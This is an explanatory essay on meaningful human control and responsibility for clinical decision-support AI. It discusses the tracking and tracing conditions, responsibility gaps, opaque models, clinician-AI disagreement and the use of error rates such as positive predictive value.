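# Meaningful human control over clinical decision-support and diagnostic AI

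## What clinical AI does and what meaningful human control requires

Clinical AI is software that gives a clinician a prediction, classification or recommendation about a patient, or that issues a diagnostic result on its own. Computerised decision aids have existed for decades, and programmers wrote the rules for the older ones by hand. Most newer systems use machine learning. Developers fit a model to large numbers of past cases, and the model uses statistical patterns in those cases to produce an output for a new patient. A doctor who acts on that output often cannot tell how the model produced it.

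Health practitioners relied on guidelines, scoring systems and protocols long before machine learning, as *Beyond the Algorithm*, a 2026 paper on AI and medical care in Africa, points out. But a doctor can read and challenge a guideline more easily than a trained model, and when the model is wrong, it may be unclear who should be held responsible for the harm. Philosophers and lawyers use the term *meaningful human control* to mean enough control over an automated system for humans to be morally responsible for what it does.

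### Four kinds of clinical AI

For questions of control, the useful way to divide these systems is by what the clinician does with the output.

Clinicians receive risk scores and alerts without requesting them. A model uses data in the patient's record, such as pulse, temperature and blood results, to compute the probability of a bad event. *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* (Pozzi and Santoni de Sio, 2026) gives the example of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which hospitals increasingly try to predict in intensive care. The nurse or doctor sees a number or a warning and decides whether to go to the bedside, but has nothing on the screen to check when the model raises no alert.

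Image-reading aids mark a suspicious patch on a scan or move the scan up the queue. The radiologist has the same scan as the software, so she can compare the mark with what she sees herself. With a language model that suggests diagnoses, the doctor types in a history and gets back a list of possible conditions, with reasons in fluent prose. She chooses what to enter and can ask follow-up questions, but the written reasons may not match the computation that produced the list.

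The remaining kind of system issues results without case review, meaning that no clinician checks the individual output before it affects the patient. Some programs that screen retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease work this way. The clinician treats the result much like a laboratory value.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* distinguishes decision support, which leaves the clinician's own assessment and range of options largely unchanged, from "effective decision influence", where the output shapes which options the clinician considers or which patients count as eligible for an operation. A tool's official description does not always show which of these applies in practice. For example, an officially advisory score has effective decision influence once surgeons routinely defer to it.

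Many American doctors report using AI, though mostly for tasks other than diagnosis. The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and early February 2026. In its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of the 1,342 who answered the question on use said they had at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), instead compares a figure of 81% with the 38%. This is a poor comparison because the 81% includes 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered, while the 38% counts only users. Even the rise from 38% to 72% needs some care, because the 2026 questionnaire listed more applications and the AMA counted partly completed responses for the first time.

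The most common use of AI was summarising research and standards of care (39%), followed by drafting discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes (30%). Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. These figures are self-reported, and doctors may not think to mention a prediction model that their hospital runs inside the record system. Still, 17% is probably a better guide than the 72% total to how many US physicians knowingly take diagnostic advice from AI.

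### Guidance control, tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out the most developed theory of meaningful human control. It builds on an account of ordinary moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued in 1998 that a person is responsible for an action only if she has *guidance control* over it. This requires, first, that the process by which she decides be "moderately reason-responsive", meaning that it would lead her to recognise strong reasons to act otherwise and to act on them, across a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. An agoraphobic who sees that he ought to go into the street to help someone but cannot do so fails this test. Second, the process must be her own, which means that she has taken responsibility for it. She sees that her decisions affect the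 world and that others may fairly praise or blame her for those effects, and she has good evidence for both beliefs. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has taken responsibility in this sense and cannot afterwards blame the coin. A victim of brainwashing may respond sensibly to reasons, but he has not taken responsibility for the process by which he decides.

Fischer and Ravizza's account of guidance control was about a single human mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and they restate the two parts of guidance control to cover the whole system of software, people and rules.

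*Tracking* is the condition that this arrangement responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people. The word comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. A thermometer tracks temperature because the mercury would stand lower in a colder room. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) give the example of a person who accepts any new job that pays more, and so tracks money but not necessarily the rewards of the work. A diagnostic system tracks a disease if it would report the disease when a patient had it, across a wide variety of patients and settings, and would not report it when the patient did not.

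A good record is not enough to pass this test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies without error. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier was responding to the snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

Tracking requires a system to respond both to the facts and to what the people concerned care about, for instance that a missed cancer is worse than an unnecessary biopsy. If their reasons changed, its behaviour should change too. A probabilistic system can qualify if it is reliable enough for its purpose. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the reasons to be human, but they do not specify whose reasons count or require them to be good. A hospital that knowingly set an alert to ignore treatable patients in order to save on staff could therefore have the system under control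 in their sense, and would deserve the blame.

*Tracing* is the condition that someone can trace the system's behaviour to at least one designer, manager or user who understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have. That person must also understand that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. The condition is modelled on the case of a drunk driver, who cannot control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible because he chose to drink beforehand. With AI, finding an earlier responsible choice means looking at several people, from developer to hospital manager to clinician, who together form a tracing chain.

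The tracing condition requires the same person to understand what the system can do and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an autonomous weapon whose programmers know its limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. As a result, no one satisfies the condition, even though everyone means well.

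### The conditions in a simple case

Suppose a hospital buys an AI that reads the chest X-rays taken in its emergency department at night and flags collapsed lungs. Flagged X-rays go straight to the doctor on duty, and the rest wait for a radiologist in the morning. The staff want untreated patients to come first, and they prefer a false alarm to a missed case.

Tracking can fail even when tracing holds. Many of the developers' training films came from patients who already had a chest drain, which shows up on an X-ray as a thin tube, and the model learned to respond to the tube. It therefore flags patients who have been treated and misses those who have not. The head of radiology found the fault by testing the model on the hospital's own films. She keeps it running while the supplier works on a correction, and she knows that any patient it harms may rightly blame her. She understands the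 system and accepts responsibility for it, so tracing holds, but the system's behaviour does not follow her reasons or anyone else's. If a doctor read every night film within the hour, the arrangement as a whole could track the staff's reasons without any change to the model. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest using separate lanes where self-driving cars cannot cope with cyclists.

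Now suppose that the model responds to the lung itself and is reliable in adults, and that the hospital admits only adults, so tracking holds. The supplier's engineers know they used no children's films in training, but assume the hospital answers for how it uses the product. The duty doctor accepts that she answers for her patients, but she believes the model works at any age and has no way to find out otherwise. The manager who signed the contract knows little about the model and regards its use as a clinical matter. Tracing fails, even though every patient so far has had the right treatment. This becomes dangerous when the hospital opens a children's ward, because no one who knows about the limit thinks it is their job to speak up. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stress that tracing is meant to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to stop the harm, as well as to identify who should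 answer for it later.

Both versions have a human in the loop, since the duty doctor looks at each flagged film before anyone treats the patient. In the first she never sees the films that matter most, and in the second she does not know the tool's limits. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a person can be present and able to intervene, yet have no influence over the important parts of the process, or too little information to use the influence she has. Their extreme example, from the weapons debate, is an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* adds that a supervisor may be ineffective simply because the system works at a speed and scale that no human can match.

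On this theory, a person can also keep control from a distance in time and space, so a system can remain under human control even if no one reviews individual cases.

Both conditions are harder to check when a model is opaque, meaning that users, and often developers, cannot follow how it reached a given output. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) connects opacity mainly with deep neural networks, which even their designers struggle to understand fully. The supplier in the X-ray case could print out every number in its model and still not know whether the lung or the tube had produced a particular flag. The 2018 definitions do not settle how much this matters. Tracing requires understanding the system's capabilities and possible effects, which seems to fall short of following each computation. But Santoni de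 Sio and van den Hoven also want the system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to human reasons, and it is unclear whether anyone can demonstrate that from the outside.

### Four responsibility gaps

A responsibility gap occurs when someone is wronged through an AI system and no person meets the conditions for being responsible. The term entered the debate through worries about who is to blame for the actions of machines that learn. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that there are four such gaps, and that the gap in blame is only one of them.

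The culpability gap concerns moral blame and legal liability. For example, a patient might die of a collapsed lung that the model missed, even though the doctor on duty had good reason to trust the model and the supplier had tested it with reasonable care. In that case, nobody did anything that would justify blaming them for the death.

The moral accountability gap arises when one person cannot explain a decision to another. The patient survives and asks why he had to wait until morning, and the doctor can tell him only that the software ranked his film low. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio consider this a serious loss in medicine even when no one is to blame, because doctors owe it to patients to justify their decisions.

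Public institutions also owe citizens explanations, and a public accountability gap exists when they cannot provide them. For example, a health authority might use a model to decide which districts get lung screening first, and then find that none of its officials can tell the last district why it was placed there.

The active responsibility gap opens before any harm occurs, when people who design or use a system are not aware enough of their duty to prevent harm, or not able or motivated to act on it. For example, a radiologist may gradually stop looking closely at unflagged films because she has come to regard finding collapsed lungs as the software's job. The danger, according to Pozzi and Santoni de Sio, is that doctors become less able to live up to their own professional standards.

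These gaps call for different remedies. Under a no-fault compensation scheme, the dead patient's family might receive money without learning why he died.

### From weapons to hospitals

The phrase "meaningful human control" began in arms control. Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, circulated papers from 2013 arguing that international law should require such control over individual attacks by autonomous weapons. Many governments quickly embraced the phrase, partly because it let them avoid the old problem of defining autonomy, according to Abbink and colleagues. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also wrote mainly about weapons. They said health care can affect people's lives as much as military operations do, but they used self-driving cars as their detailed civilian example.

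In *Towards meaningful human control. Using artificial intelligence in clinical decision making* (2020), a summary of their longer journal article, Braun, Hummel and colleagues made an early attempt to apply meaningful human control to clinical practice. They distinguish systems that serve as a tool, much like a stethoscope, from more integrated, partly autonomous systems and from fully automated ones, and they argue that the meaning of agency and responsibility shifts from one type to the next. They find the concept of meaningful human control attractive but "somewhat fuzzy". To give it content, they propose that patients help manage the data on which the systems depend, and they ask under what conditions a clinician can really decline to use a system or contradict its output. In their view, whether pressure to follow a system undermines control depends partly on how strong the evidence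 is that relying on it serves the patient better than the alternatives. Even when that evidence is strong, they hold that clinicians and patients should deliberate together about any remaining risk.

That is sensible but difficult to apply. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio complain that it gives no concrete way to tell whether the clinicians using a particular system are in control of it.

The wider literature was even vaguer. Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023), in *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, searched five databases and an existing collection of AI ethics guidelines, and found 42 health-related records that used the term, all from 2016 to 2021. Only 8 mentioned tracking and tracing, although the records that discussed the conditions for control described these two as central. In 28 of the 42, meaningful human control took up no more than a paragraph or two. The search ended in September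 2021, so it covers only early work, but in 2026 Pozzi and Santoni de Sio still called the concept underdeveloped for clinical practice.

Hille and colleagues divide control into three activities. *Enabling* control means putting the necessary conditions in place, which the records mostly described as the job of designers. *Exercising* (or "enacting") control fell mostly to clinicians, whom 25 passages named as the people in control, compared with 5 for patients. *Evaluating* control means checking whether it exists or existed. The records contained almost nothing on this, apart from 2 passages that mentioned executive authorities. This distribution is odd for a concept that is supposed to secure responsibility, because a hospital that never evaluates control cannot know whether it has it.

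The review also warns of a "labelling gap", in which a hospital or supplier treats the words "meaningful human control" as proof that a use is acceptable, although a system can be under control and still be wrong to use. Hille and colleagues think that clinicians may need control before anyone can hold them responsible for an outcome, but that clinicians, and probably others, also have a prior responsibility to make sure that control exists.

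### Three disputed questions

Most disagreement about clinical AI concerns points that the two conditions leave unsettled. One is whether anyone must be able to inspect the model. Doctors rely on trials to prescribe drugs whose mechanism they don't know, so knowing how well a model performs, and on which patients, may be enough understanding. But a model that responds to chest drains rather than disease could score very well on X-rays from patients who had drains, and the fault would stay hidden until someone checked what the model was responding to.

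Another question is who belongs in the tracing chain. Formally, one person is enough, but Pozzi and Santoni de Sio would ideally include more, and they spread control over developers, managers, doctors and patients. A longer chain makes it more likely that someone in it understands the system, but it also makes it easier for each person to assume that someone else is responsible.

Whether case review works also matters. If clinicians reliably catch wrong outputs, their review supplies much of what tracking and tracing require, and an opaque model may be tolerable. If they lack the time to look properly, or are prone to automation bias (the tendency to follow automated advice even when other available information shows it to be wrong), their review may add little beyond a signature. Experiments with clinicians, rather than philosophical argument, can settle how well review works.

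## The view that clinicians cannot control what they cannot inspect

Some philosophers and medical ethicists hold that a doctor controls an AI-influenced decision only if she can find out why the model produced its output. If they are right, a hospital that uses an opaque model cannot secure meaningful human control by having doctors review the model's outputs, however carefully they do it.

### Matthias's lung-cancer machine

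The argument dates to Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which asked who is responsible for what learning machines do. Like the theory of meaningful human control, his argument builds on Fischer and Ravizza. He held that a person is responsible only if she knows the facts surrounding her action and can choose freely among alternatives on that basis. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who has control. It specifies what the machine will do, and anyone who uses it as described accepts responsibility for the result. For example, a candle's owner is responsible if it burns the house down, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes.

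According to Matthias, nobody can write such an exact manual for a neural network. An engineer can feed it test cases and observe the output, but cannot see directly what it has learned or, more importantly, what it has failed to learn.

One of Matthias's examples is a system that Zhou and colleagues described in 2002, which looks for lung-cancer cells in microscope images of needle biopsies. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely and accepted more false alarms in return. A false alarm does not kill the patient directly, but it can cause serious financial and emotional harm. Matthias argued that it would be unfair to blame the programmer for this harm, since the programmer had done the best anyone could, and that nobody else had enough control over the machine to be blamed either.

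Matthias dismissed in a footnote the idea of having a pathologist check every result, because the system was meant for places with no experienced pathologist, such as poor rural areas. He wrote that nobody would need the machine if every machine could have an expert beside it. He also denied that a high success rate determines who is responsible, since it does not rule out an error in the case at hand.

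The example supports Matthias's conclusion less well than he thought. People chose, for a good reason, to prefer false alarms over missed cancers, and the system behaved accordingly, which counts in favour of tracking. A health official who knew the false-alarm rate, sent the machine to rural clinics anyway and accepted that patients might blame her would also satisfy tracing. Matthias worried most about machines that keep learning while in use, because earlier test results may no longer hold for them. A hospital can avoid that problem by freezing the model before using it. Most hospitals also have a doctor present who is free to disagree with the output, so the argument has to show that even she lacks control.

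### The argument in steps

Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, restates Matthias's problem for doctors, though without taking a side. An AI might produce a cancer diagnosis that the doctor cannot explain, in which case she also cannot say how anyone could have prevented or corrected a mistake in it. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. A clinician is responsible for a decision only if she has the relevant knowledge and control.
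2. If a model is opaque, she does not know why it gave this output for this patient.
3. If she does not know why it gave this output, she cannot tell whether to override it.
4. If she cannot tell when to override a model, her power to override it does not amount to control.
5. So she does not control decisions that rest on an opaque model's output, and is not responsible for them.

Most people in the debate accept the first premise in some form. The second follows from what opacity means, and *What is morally at stake when using algorithms to make medical diagnoses?* (2022) explains why it matters in medicine. We expect someone who gives a diagnosis to be able to retrace the steps that led to it, or at least reconstruct them afterwards. The fourth makes the same point as the example of the weapons operator who presses a button by reflex. The third premise is the contentious one, and its defenders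 usually argue for it from cases in which the doctor and the model disagree.

### When the doctor and the model disagree

Grote and Berens (2020) imagine a doctor who is 80% confident that a patient has one skin disease, while an algorithm reports a different disease with similar confidence. If a colleague disagreed with her, she could ask for his reasons and look for a flaw, which people are rather good at finding in others' arguments. But the algorithm gives her only a score and perhaps a map of the parts of the image that mattered. Some philosophers think that a person who disagrees with an equally competent judge should become less confident, while others think she may reasonably stand firm. Neither rule helps much here, because the doctor cannot establish how competent the algorithm is on this case. *The Deception of Certainty* compares this to a novice choosing between two experts,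 although the doctor is also one of the experts.

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a 75-year-old patient who arrives at the emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a racing heart. A scan shows a small clot in one of the minor arteries of the lung. The usual treatment is a blood thinner, but the patient has chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding from the gut, and the guidelines do not settle whether such a small clot needs treatment. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, prefers to monitor the patient closely without giving the drug. PE-TER, an imaginary AI system that performs about as well as clinicians, recommends a full dose.

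Dr Parker favours her plan because the patient is stable and, after a bad experience, afraid of bleeding. She does not know whether PE-TER's recommendation already allows for the bleeding risk. If the model gave the patient's history its proper weight and picked up a pattern among similar patients that she has missed, she should probably change her mind, but if it responded to little more than the clot on the scan, she should probably ignore it. The recommendation on her screen would be identical in both cases, so although deferring or overriding may turn out well, she can give no good reason for choosing one over the other.

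Grote and Berens also think the doctor's own interests will push her towards deferring. She can point to the system's record if she follows it and the patient bleeds, but has only her own judgement to point to if she overrides it and the clot proves fatal. Pozzi and colleagues count Grote and Berens among those who favour deference, which is a little unfair. Grote and Berens do call deferring a reasonable choice, especially for a novice, but they also say the decision lacks proper support.

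Grote and Berens consider it almost impossible for the doctor to combine her own opinion with the algorithm's, but *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (2022) suggests adding the doctor's probability for each possible diagnosis to the algorithm's, then rescaling the totals so that they sum to one. Suppose the doctor puts the probability of melanoma at 0.8 and of a harmless mole at 0.2, and the algorithm's probabilities are the reverse. Each diagnosis then totals 1.0, which rescales to 0.5. The diagnosis remains undecided, but an even chance of melanoma is ample reason for a biopsy.

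Grote and Berens warn that the two sets of figures may not mean the same thing, because neural networks tend to be overconfident. A hospital with good records can correct for this without looking inside the model. Suppose its records show that the algorithm is right only 60% of the time when it reports 0.8. The algorithm's corrected figure for melanoma is then 0.4, and the combined figure becomes 0.6. For a diagnosis with a few clear alternatives, good records can therefore give the doctor a principled way to weigh an opaque output. They help less with Dr Parker's problem, where the question is what to do and the two recommendations may rest on different facts.

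*Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (Kempt and Nagel, 2021) proposes that a doctor consult a second physician whenever an AI diagnosis contradicts her own. Unlike the AI, the second physician can exchange reasons with her and share responsibility for the decision. Pozzi and colleagues object that a patient with a lung clot may not be able to wait, and that the second physician might suggest yet another treatment. The rule also doesn't help when the doctor and the AI agree and are both wrong.

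They think disagreement can be useful even when nobody resolves it. It might lead Dr Parker to look for more evidence, or to choose a short course of blood thinners, which carries a lower risk of bleeding than the full treatment. Someone who holds the inspection view can fairly reply that the short course looks like a mere compromise. If PE-TER took no account of the bleeding history, its recommendation gave her no reason to compromise. Pozzi and colleagues give better advice when they tell clinicians to ask whether a disagreement is about the evidence, the weight it deserves or the values at stake. But they admit that the more kinds of evidence a system processes, the harder it is for Dr Parker to know which ones influenced the result.

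### What the doctor can tell the patient

Even a doctor who is willing to defer to an AI has to discuss the treatment with the patient. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, expect AI systems to surpass doctors in accuracy, reliability and knowledge. Once that happens, they argue, doctors will have a duty to bring their verdicts into line with the AI's unless something outweighs that duty. But patient-centred medicine requires doctor and patient to share information and deliberate, and a doctor who cannot understand how the system reached its verdict has little to share. She may therefore be unable to both follow the AI and support her patient's informed choice.

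Dr Parker's patient might well ask why PE-TER recommends a drug that caused trouble before. Dr Parker could answer only that the system has done well with other patients, whereas with a conventional risk score she could list the items that raised it.

This objection is most persuasive when the output is a recommendation. "Full dose" combines an estimate of what the clot may do, an estimate of the bleeding risk and a judgement about which outcome would be worse. That last judgement is partly for the patient to make, and Dr Parker cannot tell how the system made it. As Pozzi and colleagues point out, her choice and PE-TER's recommendation could both be meant to avoid risk, but different risks. If the system instead reported the chance of a dangerous clot and the chance of a major bleed under each treatment, the patient could weigh them, even if the model were just as opaque. For this purpose,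 changing what the system reports may help more than giving access to its workings. Gerdes, in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare*, goes further, arguing that rigorous validation can help to provide the kind of explainability that patients and doctors need.

### Three responsibilities and five requirements

*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) defends the clinician's role by drawing on Edmund Pellegrino and David Thomasma, who held that medicine has its own morality, derived from its aim of helping a sick and vulnerable person. Pellegrino divided clinical judgement into three questions: what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. Omeljančiuk and colleagues accept that AI can help with the first two but think the last requires a human who can bear three kinds of responsibility.

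*Epistemic* responsibility concerns how a clinician applies what she knows to an individual, since an accurate prediction does not itself justify a treatment. *Relational* responsibility means responding to the patient as a person who is suffering. *Phronetic* responsibility, from Aristotle's word for practical wisdom, means judging what is right in a particular case, including when to set aside a standard protocol. Dr Parker would have to decide whether a result that holds for many patients applies to this one, take the fear of bleeding seriously, and perhaps depart from the usual treatment because of it.

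They derive five requirements for meaningful human control:

- *Primacy of clinical judgement.* The clinician must be free to set the output aside, so a risk score counts as evidence rather than a verdict.
- *No forced automation.* Disagreeing must be as easy as agreeing. Imaging software breaks this rule if it moves on automatically when the radiologist accepts a finding but demands a justification when she rejects it.
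- *Traceability and explainability.* The clinician must understand enough about how the system generates its outputs to recognise when one does not fit her patient.
- *Transparency towards patients.* Patients should know that AI is contributing to their care, and what its purpose, benefits, risks and limits are.
- *Retained clinical authority.* Hospitals decide which tools are available, but the clinician decides which of them to use in a given case.

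The last requirement is hard to reconcile with the fourth. Omeljančiuk and colleagues say that a patient's right to consent to treatment should not limit the clinician's choice of decision-support tools. A patient could therefore learn that AI is shaping the diagnosis but have no right to refuse its use.

Omeljančiuk and colleagues answer two objections that bear directly on opacity. The first is that AI changes little because doctors already share decisions with teams and consultants. They reply that each member of a team can, in principle, explain what they contributed, and others can question it, whereas nobody may be able to reconstruct what an opaque model contributed. The second objection is that doctors ought to follow a system that is more accurate than they are. Omeljančiuk and colleagues agree that it would be unprofessional to refuse, without justification, a tool shown to reduce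 errors, but they think accuracy creates a duty to consult the tool, not to defer to it.

That distinction is reasonable, but it does not help Dr Parker, who has consulted PE-TER and still does not know how much weight to give its answer.

### What kind of understanding the argument needs

The phrase "why it gave this output" can mean at least three things. A doctor might understand the model's mechanism, the computation that turns inputs into outputs. She might know the grounds of a particular output, such as whether the patient's bleeding history affected it. Or she might know the system's limits, including what data it uses and which patients it handles badly. The argument's third premise is far more plausible on some of these readings than on others.

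The argument is too broad if it requires knowledge of the mechanism, because it would also mean that doctors are not responsible for prescribing drugs such as lithium, whose mechanism nobody fully understands.

Defenders of the argument can say that drugs are a poor comparison. A drug is the same substance in every hospital, while an algorithm may work in one and fail in another, as Omeljančiuk and colleagues note. A drug also acts on the patient after the doctor has made her judgement, whereas an AI output becomes part of that judgement. These differences are good reasons to test models locally and rely on them cautiously, but neither shows that a doctor must understand the computation.

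A specialist's intuition is a closer comparison. An experienced radiologist may be sure that a shadow is cancer without being able to say why, and a junior doctor may rightly act on her judgment. Matthias himself acknowledged that we cannot look into other people's heads either, and that we use examinations and observation to find out what they know. The usual reply is that the junior doctor can question the radiologist. The reasons she gives may not be the ones behind her judgment, but she can reconsider if he gives her a new fact, such as that the patient had surgery at that spot last year.

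The junior doctor learns something about the grounds for the opinion from this exchange, but nothing about the mechanism behind it. A doctor could sometimes learn as much about a software recommendation. Dr Parker could remove the bleeding history from a copy of the record, run PE-TER again and see whether the recommendation changed. If it stayed the same, she would have some reason to suspect that the history had little effect. This test is harder with a scan, which may have no single item to remove, and a busy emergency doctor may not have time for it. Explanations generated by software might take less effort, but Pozzi and colleagues cite work suggesting that they can give users a false sense of justification.

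Knowing a system's limits is often enough to control it. If Dr Parker knows that PE-TER uses only the scan, she has an excellent reason to give its recommendation less weight, even though she understands nothing about how it works. Omeljančiuk and colleagues implicitly accept this. For image-reading tools, they require at minimum that the clinician know the system's tested performance, its known ways of failing and the kinds of patients in its training data, all of which concern its limits. Their complaint that nobody can reconstruct what the model contributed would suggest a much stricter requirement.

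The argument therefore fails as a general claim about opaque models, but it applies to a narrower set of cases. Suppose PE-TER uses the patient's full record, has done well with patients of this age and kidney function, and still recommends a drug that Dr Parker thinks dangerous. Its known limits give her no reason to discount the output, and she cannot tell from its past performance whether it has taken her concern into account. She needs to know why it recommended the drug, and if she cannot find out, her power to override it gives her much less control than it seems to.

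Even then, the last step of the argument needs care, because blame is only one part of responsibility. Giubilini discusses Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own but still owes the family an apology and an account of what happened. Giubilini adopts Maximilian Kiener's explanation that the driver owes these because he caused a harm he had a duty to guard against. Doctors have such a duty towards their patients. If Dr Parker follows PE-TER and the patient bleeds, she may be blameless, but she still owes the patient an explanation, part of which she may have no way to find out.

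## The view that clinicians stay responsible without inspecting the model

Many writers on medical AI think a clinician can be responsible for a decision based on an opaque model, and they defend this with two arguments. The *reliability argument* is that she can learn enough about a model from tests to use it responsibly, so she has the knowledge that responsibility requires. The *role argument* is that she owes her patients an account of their treatment because she is their doctor, even if she did not fully control it. A hospital that relies on the role argument alone could leave doctors answering for tools they know nothing about.

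### Judging a model by its results

Alex John London complained in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that clinicians routinely overestimate their own skill at diagnosis and prediction. They also undervalue actuarial methods, which calculate predictions from data on past patients and often do better than clinicians.

The philosopher London gave the reliability argument its best-known form in 2019. He argued that medical knowledge of causes is patchy, though critics of opaque models expect medicine to resemble structural engineering, where an expert can explain why a bridge will stand by calculating the loads on it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and when they adjust a treatment for a patient's age or other illnesses, they often cannot say exactly what guided them.

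London added that plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations for breast cancer because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually proved them wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A in the hope of preventing it. More of them developed cancer and died than in the comparison group. London concluded that a blanket preference for simpler models over more accurate ones is "a lethal prejudice" unless patients gain something else.

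He thought that accuracy in general was not enough, and wanted regulators to restrict each system to the tasks on which it had been tested, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. He also thought developers should test the system on several datasets, compare it with ordinary care in a trial that measures patient outcomes, and keep checking it afterwards. This partly answers the objection that a model, unlike a drug, may work in one hospital and fail in another.

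Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, defend interpretable systems against the charge of lethal prejudice. They argue that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate but opaque one, and that a tool doctors refuse to use helps nobody. This is a fair point about which systems to build, but it does not show that doctors who use an opaque system lack control over their decisions.

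A harder case for London's view is a neural network for pneumonia that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. It gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death than other patients, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care and the extra treatment kept more of them alive. A hospital that used the score to decide who could safely go home might have sent away some of the people who most needed care. Caruana's team therefore preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the weight given to asthma and correct it. London replied that the score accurately predicted who would die under usual care, that the mistake would be to use it for a different purpose, and that each use should therefore be tested separately.

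London is right about what the score meant. But the model would have done well in any test on past records, because the asthmatic patients in those records had also received intensive care. To find the danger from results alone, someone would have had to try the score on real admission decisions, and patients might have died. Looking inside the model is a much safer way to find such faults. Still, the people who need to look are the developers and whoever evaluates the model before a hospital buys it, and the doctor at the bedside needs to know what they found.

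### What a doctor can know from the outside

Without inspecting a model, a clinician can know four useful things about it:

- *Intended use*, meaning the decision for which developers built and tested the model. A prediction of deaths under usual care does not tell her who can safely go without that care.
- *Tested population*, including the ages, illnesses and hospitals of the patients in the tests. Results from adult X-rays say little about children.
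- *Error rates*, with missed cases and false alarms counted separately, because they do different kinds of harm.
- *Known failure conditions*, such as a blurred image, a new type of scanner or a chest drain in the picture.

Error rates are easy to misread. A test's *sensitivity* is the proportion of people with the disease whom it flags, and its *specificity* is the proportion of people without the disease whom it clears. If both are 90%, it is tempting to think that a positive result has a 90% chance of being right. But that chance, called the *positive predictive value*, also depends on prevalence, the proportion of the tested patients who have the disease:

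positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The same test gives very different results in two groups of 1,000 patients:

| | 20% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Correct positive results | 180 | 18 |
| False positive results | 80 | 98 |
| Positive results that are right | 180 of 260 (69%) | 18 of 116 (16%) |
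| Negative results that are wrong | 20 of 740 (2.7%) | 2 of 884 (0.2%) |

A specialist clinic might resemble the first group and a screening programme the second. If a doctor moved from the clinic to the screening programme and kept treating every flag as probably correct, she would be wrong about more than five flags in six. Studying the model's computation would not prevent this mistake, because the mistake is about her patients. To avoid it, she would need to know the two error rates and roughly how common the disease is where she works.

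The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both places. They may differ, since early-stage disease is often harder to detect. This is one reason for hospitals to test models on their own patients.

### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, base the reliability argument on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer cannot describe the process. They call its application to software *computational reliabilism*. They imagine a system called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses. They argue that medical staff are justified in believing that a dose is right if dose-AI is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time.

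Durán and Jongsma judge whether a system is reliable using four indicators that Durán and Nico Formanek had proposed for computer simulations. The first is verification and validation, in which developers compare the system's answers with known solutions and experimental data. The second is robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects the core features of the model or only a poor simplification in it. The third is the record of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and the fourth is experts' judgment of the system's results. Durán and Jongsma stress expert judgment in medicine, partly because reliability varies between institutions. They mention Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, which was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen.

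They prefer these indicators to explanation software because they think explanations raise the same problem again. Suppose a second program produces a heat map meant to show which parts of a mole led the first program to report melanoma. The doctor then needs a reason to trust the heat map, and the second program may be as opaque as the first.

This shows that a doctor should not accept an explanation just because it looks convincing. Explanations may still be useful, because she can judge explanation software by its results too. For example, a heat map passes one test if covering the part of the picture it highlights changes the diagnosis and covering other parts does not. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* similarly argues that even approximate explanations can give users a better practical understanding of an opaque system and make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate.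 Durán and Jongsma partly allow for this, since they suggest adding transparency to their list of indicators. At one point they even call it "necessary, although not sufficient", which is hard to reconcile with their claim that reliabilism can do without it.

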